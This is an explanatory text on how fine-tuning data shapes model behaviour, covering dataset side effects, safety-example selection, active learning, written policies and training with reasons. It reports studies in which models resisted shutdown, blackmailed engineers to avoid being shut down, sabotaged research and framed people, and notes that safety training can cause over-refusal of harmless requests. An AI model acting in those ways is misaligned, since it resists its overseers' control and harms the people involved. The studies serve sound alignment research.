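A good explanation should help people predict what a dataset will do before they train on it. To make this testable, Ye and colleagues built a program that searches for datasets with surprising side effects. It fine-tuned a small model on candidate datasets of about 150 questions and answers, and favoured those that looked ordinary but produced one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 such datasets. One of them contains everyday questions and answers, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

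Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read examples from some of these datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would produce. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours and any of them counted. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but this overstates its ability. When it missed the behaviour the search had aimed for, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to produce. If only the intended behaviour counts, the model scored 57%, the researchers 21% and random guessing 12.5%. The search had favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so people may do better on ordinary ones.

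In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) created a standard task for predicting how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. A forecaster receives a description of a model, a dataset and a kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, and gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that behaviour more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning tends to cause in the same model. The researchers measured each behaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions and assembled over 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 behaviours. The final test had 426 questions about the five strongest models and about datasets that the forecaster had not trained on.

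The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the behaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models asked to predict the effects on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

The researchers got a better result by splitting the task up. One model reads through the dataset and writes a short report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. Another uses the report and some of the examples to rate how strongly the data pushes towards each behaviour. A logistic regression, the same kind of linear classifier that the company fitted to its frozen features, then combines four numbers into a score, which it converts to a probability in the same way:

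score = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

Here α is how often the behaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs, γ is the dataset's rating for that behaviour, B is the dataset's highest rating for any behaviour, and b is how often the model already behaves this way. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The regression gives a probability of 12% when all four are average. B and γ usually rise together, and if both are one standard deviation above average, the probability is 48%. The regression relies mainly on B, which fits the earlier finding that data that strongly pushes a model towards one kind of bad behaviour tends to cause several.

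This forecaster scored 0.801. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.173 for always forecasting the actual rate of 22%. This is an improvement but still leaves a lot of uncertainty. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real chat data, the resulting models often did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an automated audit of longer conversations showed no clear benefit.

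The prompted models saw only 100 of the 1,000 examples in each dataset, but this doesn't seem to explain their poor forecasts. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 with 50, 100, 200 and 350 examples, both forecast best with 100 and slightly worse with 200 or 350. This suggests that the models had seen enough of the data but failed to work out what training on it would do, though the comparison covers only 136 questions about two datasets.

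Evidence from actual training helped more. When prompted models could also see what had happened to weaker models fine-tuned on the same data, their scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model they saw. The company could therefore fine-tune a small model on its chatbot examples and ask it about unrelated subjects before training the real one. This check can still miss side effects, because the same data doesn't always affect different models in the same way. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five other models tested, but this fell to 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict.

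### Limiting the damage

Emergent misalignment seems fairly easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice kept some of its tendency to write insecure code, and did so more often than the model trained on secure code.

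Internal features may also give an early warning of misalignment. In sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with 5% bad examples, when the model's answers still looked normal.

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can also weaken the safeguards trained into a model. A common precaution is to mix in safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. *DataRx*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), is a method for choosing them. It favours requests the model currently handles badly, on the grounds that a model learns little from an example it already gets right.

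The method first records the model's activations on 100 refusals and on 100 answers that comply with harmful requests, and averages each group. Any other answer then gets a refusal score, which is its similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average harmful answer, averaged over the model's layers. For each candidate example, the program compares the recommended answer with the answer the model gives by itself:

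priority = refusal score of recommended answer − refusal score of model's own answer

Suppose the recommended refusal scores 0.30. If the model already refuses the request, its own answer might score 0.28, and the example gets a priority of 0.02. If the model complies and its answer scores −0.20, the priority is 0.50. The program selects the examples with the highest priority.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as school maths and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per task. The safety examples came from either BeaverTails or Aegis, two public collections. The table shows how often, on average, Llama3-8B-Instruct then answered harmful requests unsafely.

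| Training data | Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | Unsafe answers, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Task examples only | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| With random safety examples | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| With refusals spread evenly over kinds of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| With examples chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Much of the fall from 59.2% to 13.7% comes from how bad the random examples were. They made the model far less safe than adding no examples did, probably because the BeaverTails collection includes poor answers. DataRx selects only from refusals, so the third row is a fairer comparison. Relative to that row, DataRx still halves the rate of unsafe answers with BeaverTails and lowers it slightly with Aegis.

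Results were weaker for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had poor safeguards to begin with. After training on examples that DataRx chose from BeaverTails, it still gave unsafe answers to 62.4% of harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of safety examples, safer models generally refused more harmless requests. The company would have to watch for this in particular, because some of its customers will want to know how to report a threat, and a chatbot trained on too many refusals might turn them away.

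## Which cases should be labelled, and how are the gaps found?

Suppose the company has sorted 1,000 messages from the friendliest to the most hostile and wants to find the cut-off beyond which every message is a threat. If an expert labels ten messages at random, the most hostile one labelled harmless and the least hostile one labelled a threat will be about 180 places apart on average, and the cut-off could be anywhere between them. The company would need 708 random labels to have an even chance of labelling both messages next to the cut-off.

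It can do much better by asking about message 500 first. If that is a threat, the cut-off must come earlier, so the next question is about message 250, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities. The cut-off could be in any of 1,001 places, so ten labels are enough. Someone who already knew the cut-off could teach it with two labels, one for the last harmless message and one for the first threat.

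*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares the same three approaches. With *n* random labels, the error is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. With well-chosen questions, the error halves with each label, and with a teacher, two labels are enough.

### Letting the program choose the questions

In active learning, the learning program chooses which cases a person labels. The most common way to find informative messages is uncertainty sampling, in which the program fits a model to the existing labels and selects the unlabelled messages whose predicted probability of being a threat is closest to 0.5. Another is to train several models and select the messages on which they disagree most. If the program selects many messages at once, it also has to choose ones that differ from each other, because the 20 most uncertain messages may be near copies.

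Uncertainty sampling would help with the swear-word classifier described earlier. It gives "I know where your sister parks" a probability of 0.18 and "Damn, that was a great show" 0.82. Both are wrong, but the classifier is less confident about these messages than about typical ones, so they would be selected for labelling sooner. This works only because the classifier gives some weight to the intention to harm. If it used only swearing, it would be as confident about these two messages as about any others, and uncertainty sampling would not prioritise them.

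Active learning also makes labelling mistakes do more harm, because each label matters more. If an expert mislabels 5% of messages, the chance that at least one of the ten answers in the search for the cut-off is wrong is about 40%, and a mistake on message 500 sends the search into the wrong half. Taking the majority verdict of three experts reduces that chance to about 7% if their mistakes are independent, but it takes 30 labels instead of ten.

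The company also can't use the chosen messages to estimate the error on the population, because those error bounds hold only for random cases. It still has to label a separate random sample for testing.

### How few examples could a teacher use?

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how many examples a teacher needs in general. They start with a set *C* of rules that the learner might consider. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of labelled examples that this rule matches and no other rule in *C* does. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

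TD(C) = max over rules c in C of [length of the shortest teaching sequence for c]

It is 2 for the cut-off. The definition requires the examples to work for any learner that matches them. Otherwise the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing on a code, such as showing message 617 to mean "the cut-off is at 617", whatever its label.

A second example is closer to the company's real problem. The company describes each message by ten yes-or-no properties, and it knows that a threat is any message with all the properties on some list. Any subset of the ten could be that list, so there are 1,024 possible rules. In this example, the correct list is "describes harm", "is aimed at a real person" and "is meant seriously".

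The teacher first shows a threat that has these three properties and none of the other seven. This proves that none of the seven, which might include swearing, is necessary. The teacher then shows three harmless messages, each identical to the threat except that it lacks a different one of the three properties. These prove that all three are necessary, so four labels are enough to identify one rule out of 1,024. In general, Goldman and Kearns show that teaching a rule of this kind with *r* necessary properties takes *r* + 1 examples, or *r* if every property is necessary.

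A program that chose which cases to have labelled would need ten labels in the worst case, because no single label is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rules. It can never need fewer labels than the teaching dimension, because a teacher could present the same labelled cases in the same order.

Four labels are enough here because the learner considers only rules of one form. If any rule were possible, the teacher would have to label all 1,024 kinds of message. Even a small set of possible rules can require many labels. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of message, and the learner considers the rule "flag every kind" and 1,000 alternatives that each exempt a different kind. The teacher can teach any of the alternatives with one label, by showing its exception. But teaching "flag every kind" takes 1,000 labels, because each label rules out only one alternative.

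Finding the shortest teaching sequence is NP-hard in general, but choosing the example that rules out the most remaining wrong rules at each step comes reasonably close. The company could apply this method to a list of wrong rules it suspects its classifier is learning, such as "threats contain swear words", "threats contain violent words" and "messages with 'haha' are jokes". The message "I know where your sister parks haha" contradicts all three if the expert correctly labels it a threat.

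### What a learner can infer from the choice of examples

The learners so far have used the labels but ignored that somebody chose the examples. Whether they can use that fact depends on how the person chose them. In weak sampling, someone draws cases without regard to the rule and then labels them. In strong sampling, someone deliberately draws examples of what they want to teach.

Say an expert gives the learner three examples of what to flag, and all three threaten physical violence. The learner is considering two rules, which it thinks equally likely. "Threats of violence" covers 1,000 messages in the pool, and "hostile messages" covers those and 9,000 others. Under weak sampling, both rules give the three messages the right label, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. Under strong sampling, the learner can also ask how likely the expert was to pick these messages. If the expert draws at random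 from the messages that a rule covers, then for any rule that covers all *n* examples:

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of messages the rule covers)ⁿ

This is (1/1,000)³ for the narrow rule and (1/10,000)³ for the broad one, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. If the expert had meant all hostile messages, it would be very unlikely for all three examples to be about violence.

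A learner can infer even more if it knows that a helpful teacher chose the examples. In the search for the cut-off, a teacher might show only message 618 and label it a threat. An ordinary learner would know only that the cut-off is no later than message 618. A learner that expects the teacher to pick the most useful example could conclude that 618 is the first threat. But this relies on an understanding between teacher and learner, close to the kind that Goldman and Kearns excluded, and the learner will draw the wrong conclusion if the teacher chose the example for another reason.

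Ordinary fine-tuning of a classifier makes no such inference. The logistic loss depends only on the probability of each label given its message, not on how the messages were chosen. This is sometimes an advantage. The company found its threats by searching for violent words, so a learner that assumed they were a random sample of all threats would wrongly conclude that threats nearly always contain violent words.

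### Pairs that differ in one respect

Goldman and Kearns' teacher used pairs of examples that differed in only one property. If one of the pair is a threat and the other isn't, that property must be part of the rule. The company can make these pairs by editing messages it already has. For example, changing one word turns the threat "I'll break your damn legs" into "I'll break your damn record", which isn't a threat. Both contain a swear word, so swearing can't explain why their labels differ.

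The swear-word classifier shows how much one pair can do. Its score was w₁ × swearing + w₂ × harm, where swearing is 1 or −1 and harm is 0.5 or −0.5, and a positive score means "threat". To get both messages right, the classifier needs

w₁ + 0.5w₂ > 0 and w₁ − 0.5w₂ < 0

The second condition means that w₂ must be more than twice w₁. Training on the original labels had instead set w₁ to 2 and w₂ to 1. Any weights that meet both conditions also give the right answers for "I know where your sister parks" and "Damn, that was a great show", although neither message is in the pair.

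Because the company stops training at 99% agreement, training could end while the model still gets a single pair wrong, so the company should add several pairs or give them more weight in the loss. It should also vary its edits. If the experts always made a threat harmless by changing the last word, the model might learn to rely only on the last word.

### Correcting a shortcut with a small balanced set

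A classifier that relies on a spurious feature has often learned the right feature too. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) demonstrated this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land.

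The researchers first trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. They then tested it on unusual combinations, such as waterbirds on land, and it was right only 38.4% of the time on the combination where it did worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 94%, almost as high as that of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features into a prediction, gave too much weight to the background.

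Their remedy is to keep the network's features and replace only the last layer:

1. Train the network on all the training images in the usual way.
2. Take a small held-out set with equal numbers of each combination, here waterbirds and landbirds on water and on land.
3. Freeze the network, discard its last layer, and fit a new linear classifier to its features on the balanced set. A penalty encourages the classifier to ignore most of them.

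The table compares accuracy before and after this step. "Worst group" means the combination of label and spurious feature on which the model was least accurate.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Is this person blond? | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Does one sentence contradict or follow from another? | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
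| Is this comment toxic? | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The average falls because it weights each combination by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature usually predicted the right label. The last task is the most similar to the company's. On that task, the worst group remained far below the average even after retraining.

The new layer can use only features that the network has already learned. In another experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a picture of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the label. Because the digit was much easier to recognise than the vehicle, the network's features held much less usable information about the vehicle. When 1% of the training images broke the pattern, the researchers could recover the vehicle information accurately. A few exceptions in the original training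 data can therefore make a later correction possible.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found a similar improvement on Waterbirds and also tried the method on skin photographs, where the spurious feature was a patch in the picture. Accuracy on malignant cases without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign cases without one fell significantly. According to the paper, a better score for the worst group may not mean that the model has stopped using every unwanted feature.

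A balanced set for the company might contain ten threats with swearing, ten threats without swearing, ten non-threatening messages with swearing, and ten non-threatening messages without swearing. But to collect those 40 messages, the company has to know that swearing is the problem.

### Training rules that disagree

Another method looks for the competing rules automatically. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a single network with two or more heads, separate output layers that share the same features. They train every head to match the labelled set, but also train the heads to give unrelated answers on the unlabelled pool. If the labelled set contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A person can then determine which head is right by labelling one picture of a cow in the desert.

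The loss has three parts:

total loss = labelled loss of every head + λ₁ × mutual information between heads on the pool + λ₂ × penalty for lopsided answers

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If two heads each flag half of the pool, it is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one answer determines the other. It is zero only when the answers are independent, so that the heads agree on half of the cases by chance. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a second head that reverses the first one's answers on the pool while relying on the same feature. The last part of the loss stops a head from giving the whole pool the same label.

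The program then finds the cases in the pool on which the heads disagree most. A person labels those cases, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right. With two heads, Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels. On one artificial task, a single label was enough.

They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the labelled set. Two networks trained independently got 34.8% right on the worst group, and using extra labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. Both had learned the background, and the company runs the same risk if it only trains its classifier several times with different random seeds. The network with disagreeing heads reached 82.4%. With four labels from the pool, the method also beat last-layer retraining and one other method, both of which used 128. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because only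 it learned from the unlabelled pool.

Results on other tasks varied. Lee and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on images from some hospitals and tested it on images from another. Their method reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for FixMatch, the self-training method described earlier. But when the task was recognising blond hair, its accuracy on the group it handled worst was only 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% on the same measure when the researchers tuned its settings on labels that identified the groups, and 40.6% when they didn't. The new method therefore has the greatest advantage when researchers don't know which groups a classifier is likely to get wrong.

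*CoinRun* applies a similar idea to the agent that ran past the coin. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had an agent explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between the goals by looking at one picture for each, which provided one bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen goal as its reward.

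The corrected agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for the program that moved right and jumped at random. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals without asking anyone got it in 65.4%. In one level, the corrected agent went back for a coin that the standard agent had passed without collecting.

Some of this gain may come from practice, because the corrected agent had practised on levels of the new kind and the standard one hadn't. The corrected agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper describes what it produces but doesn't explain how it works in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Armstrong works for Aligned AI, which has a commercial interest in the method. The experiments by Lee and colleagues are better evidence for the general approach, because they published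 their loss function and code.

### A few hundred expert labels at Google

The Google Research project mentioned earlier, which replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with a few hundred from experts, also depended on choosing the right cases. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* describes the selection as a loop, with clickbait advertisements as the example:

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large collection of advertisements.
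2. A program sorts those labelled "clickbait" into clusters by similarity, does the same for those labelled "benign", and looks for places where clusters of the two kinds overlap.
3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of advertisements that are very similar but have different labels, and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. The team uses some of the experts' labels, chosen at random, to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it. The improved model then starts the next round.

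The pairs in step 3 resemble the contrasting pairs above, except that the program finds them in existing data. The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as much as they agree with each other, or when the model stops improving.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

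For example, suppose two experts label 100 messages and each flags 40. They flag the same 35 and pass the same 55, so they agree on 90%. If each had flagged 40% at random, they would both have flagged 16% and both passed 36%, for a chance agreement of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.79. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. If an expert flags 5% of messages, a classifier that never flags anything agrees with the expert 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0.

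The table shows each model's agreement with the experts. Agreement among the experts was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

| Model size | Task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

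The smaller model did only as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 from the crowd, while the larger model did better with expert labels. This fits the earlier finding that larger pretrained models need fewer labels, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's own products, for which the post includes no detailed results.

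This comparison changed several things at once. The crowd agreed with the experts only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.41, so the expert labels were more accurate as well as better chosen. About 40% of the experts' examples were positive, compared with about 5% of the crowd's. All the models were tested on borderline cases that the loop had selected, which probably favours the models trained on such cases. The scores therefore don't show how either kind of model would do on ordinary advertisements. To separate the effect of selection from that of label quality, the team would have needed the experts to label a random set of the same size. The post reports that selection isn't enough by itself, since expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement with one another was above 0.8.

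Similar loops can choose training examples for chatbots. *Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning* updates the selection several times during training and reports that a much smaller model can guide it, which reduces the compute needed.

### Kinds of message that aren't in the pool

All the automatic methods above can only choose from the cases they are given. If the company runs them on the 10,000 messages that its search for violent words returned, none of them can select "I know where your sister parks", because the search missed it. Running them on all 10 million messages would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with threats made by sending a map of someone's street, because nobody can send one until the company introduces location sharing.

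Disagreement between rules has the same limit. Lee and colleagues' unlabelled images included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If the pool had contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, a head that relied on the bird and a head that relied on the background would have classified every image the same way, leaving no disagreement for a person to settle.

People can write the missing cases. Before introducing location sharing, the company could ask its staff to invent threats that use a map, along with harmless messages that use one in the same way, and have experts label both. This adds only the kinds of message that somebody thinks of, so the company also has to keep looking at new traffic. If a new kind makes up 1% of messages, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, and an expert can read that many in two and a half hours.

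## Do written rules and reasons convey intentions better than examples?

The company could also write down what it wants. An instruction such as "Flag a message if its sender intends to harm a person" applies to every message, including kinds that don't exist yet, such as threats made with a map. It also excludes the swear-word rule, even if nobody suspected it. But someone has to interpret the words. "Harm" might mean only physical injury or also include getting someone fired. "A person" might mean only the recipient or anyone at all, and "intends" may or may not cover a conditional threat.

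Two readings of each term give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the rule. The company can show which version it means by labelling three examples: "I'll get you fired", "I'll break your brother's legs" and "Call me again and I'll break your legs". Each label halves the number of versions left. Without the written rule, the same three labels would leave 2^1,021 of the 2^1,024 possible rules in the earlier example with ten yes-or-no properties. However, examples clarify a rule only for the cases they cover. A label for "I'll get you fired" doesn't settle what to do with "I'll tell your landlord about the dog".

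In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare written rules to statutes and examples to precedents. Statutes state general rules, and precedents show how those rules apply to particular situations.

### How many labels is a prompt worth?

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) made an early attempt to measure what a written description adds to a labelled set. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, in two ways. The ordinary way was to add a new output layer, which starts with no information about the task. The other was to turn each case into a text with a gap for the model to fill. The company, for instance, could follow each message with "Is this message a threat?" and a gap, and count "yes" as a threat. The model has already learned to predict missing words, so the question may give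 it some information about the task before it sees any labels.

The researchers trained both versions on sets of increasing size, starting with 10 labels, in 1,892 training runs. They then compared how many labels each version needed to reach the same accuracy:

advantage = average over accuracy levels of (labels needed without the prompt − labels needed with it)

If the ordinary version needs 400 labels to reach 80% and the prompted version needs 100, the prompted version's advantage at that level is 300 labels. The last column of the table shows the results when answers such as "yes" and "no" were replaced with random first names, so the model had to learn from the labels what each name meant.

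| Task | Advantage of the prompt, in labels | Advantage with names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 752 | 453 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 282 | −122 |
| WiC: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | −424 | −70 |

On MNLI, nearly all of the advantage remained when the answers were meaningless. Much of it may therefore have come from giving the model a familiar format, a text with a missing word, rather than from describing the task. The wording of the question also made little difference in most cases. The figure of 3,500 labels is thus a poor guide to how much information a description contains. On WiC, the prompt did worse than the ordinary method. RoBERTa-large is also tiny by current standards, and it needed labels even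 with a prompt.

### Classifying from a policy alone

Newer models can apply a written policy without any labels for the task. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a policy and a message, reason about them in writing, and give a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. If the messaging company opened its service to teenagers, it could add a paragraph about their slang on the same day. It could also start from the ready-made policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

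In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger model's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was based on and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. These numbers look low partly because the test is strict. A model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

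Labels still had an advantage when there were enough of them. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. The messaging company has only 300 training labels, so a written policy may well be the better starting point. (Models have improved since this comparison, which may have changed how many labels a classifier needs to win.)

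The reasoning model is also slow and expensive to run. For some kinds of content, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find the messages that need attention and passes only those to its internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner. If the company's own classifier passed on 1% of its 10 million messages, the reasoning model would have to process 100,000. OpenAI also used labelled examples to train Safety Reasoner, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. People had to label many cases under various policies before the model could apply a new policy well.

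### Using labels to repair the policy

A small labelled set can also show where a policy is unclear. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a loop for this:

1. Experts write a policy, choose a small number of examples and label them according to the policy. These form the reference set.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
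3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask the model to explain its labels, and clarify the policy where it is ambiguous. They then repeat the process from step 2 until they are satisfied.

Suppose the model flags "I'll sue you" because a lawsuit would harm the recipient, while the experts labelled it "no threat". They could add a sentence to the policy saying that legal action doesn't count as harm. That sentence also covers "My lawyer will call you" and "See you in court", which nobody has labelled. A disagreement can also reveal a mistake by the experts. If the model flags "I know where your sister parks haha", its explanation might make them reconsider treating "haha" as a sign of a joke.

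OpenAI says this process cuts policy development time from months to hours. But the experts fit the policy's text to the reference set, so the company would need new labelled messages to test the final policy. Agreement on the reference set also doesn't test parts of the policy that none of its messages involve, such as a sentence about maps.

A company needs rules for how its chatbot should reply as well as which requests it should refuse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when such rules are vague. In one experiment, some people who ranked chatbot answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

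Mu and colleagues at OpenAI divided their policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. A linear formula turns these estimates into a reward and adds it to the score from a reward model, which had learned from human comparisons how helpful an answer is:

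total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a number that depends on the answer, such as the probability that it contains an apology, and each *w* is a weight. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high total.

Suppose a customer asks the company's chatbot to write a threat, and the grader is certain about every statement. The weights might be 1 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −3 for providing the threat. If the helpfulness score is 2 for providing the threat and 0.5 for either kind of refusal, the totals are:

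- providing the threat: 2 − 3 = −1
- a judgmental refusal: 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5
- a polite refusal: 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write answers of known quality to each request, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer containing the forbidden material. The policy determines their ranking, so nobody had to rank them by hand.

The researchers used 518 answers labelled by people to improve the grader's instructions. Sparrow, an earlier system with written rules, used more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback about safety. The two were about equally safe, but the human-feedback version refused many more harmless requests. A version trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so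 the rules added 1.3 points to its score, less than the 5.4-point lead over the human-feedback version.

Besides the 518 labels, the system also relied on the reward model's own human data. How well the rules worked also depended on the grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. These figures may be a little high, because the researchers had used the same 518 answers to improve the instructions.

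### Good actions with and without reasons

Someone who labels a case can also explain the label. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such explanations at Anthropic on the company's own models. In earlier research, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The new experiments measured the average rate of bad behaviour across three such tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of cases.

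The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then instructed the model to think carefully about its role, be open and respect rules, generated new transcripts, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still avoided the bad action in every transcript, but it now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation in its answer instead of ignoring the opportunity. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%.

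| Training data | Size | Average rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last set had almost nothing in common with the tests. In it, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical problem, whereas in the tests the AI itself had to act. This set still achieved the same result as the larger set of test-like dilemmas, with 1/28 as much data.

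The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a held-out test, an automated audit covering many other kinds of bad behaviour. It did better than the models trained on both the smaller and larger test-like sets. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test those dilemmas resembled, but it behaved badly far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

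Reasons could help because the same action can fit many rules. An assistant that reads about an engineer's affair and carries on answering email may be following "don't coerce people" or "ignore gossip". A sentence explaining that coercion is wrong makes the first more likely. The company's experts could label "I know where your sister parks" a threat "because it implies that the sender could find her", a reason that has nothing to do with swearing. If writing each reason took another 30 seconds, 300 labels would take five hours instead of two and a half. A linear classifier on frozen features couldn't use these reasons, but the company could fine-tune a language model to write the reason before its verdict.

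The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the instructions used to produce the new transcripts also asked for honesty and respect for rules, which may have changed the transcripts in other ways. The number of transcripts doesn't seem to explain the result, since some of the comparisons gave similar results when every set had 8,000. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

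Anthropic trained the models, ran the tests and used Claude to write much of the data, so independent replication would be valuable. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results, and that they can't rule out bad behaviour in situations they didn't test.

### Explaining the rule before showing the examples

Developers can also train a model on explanations before fine-tuning it on examples. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they train it on ordinary documents, such as articles and reports, that describe how it should behave and why.

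Bayes' rule shows why the same examples might then have a different effect:

P(rule | documents, labels) ∝ P(rule | documents) × P(labels | rule)

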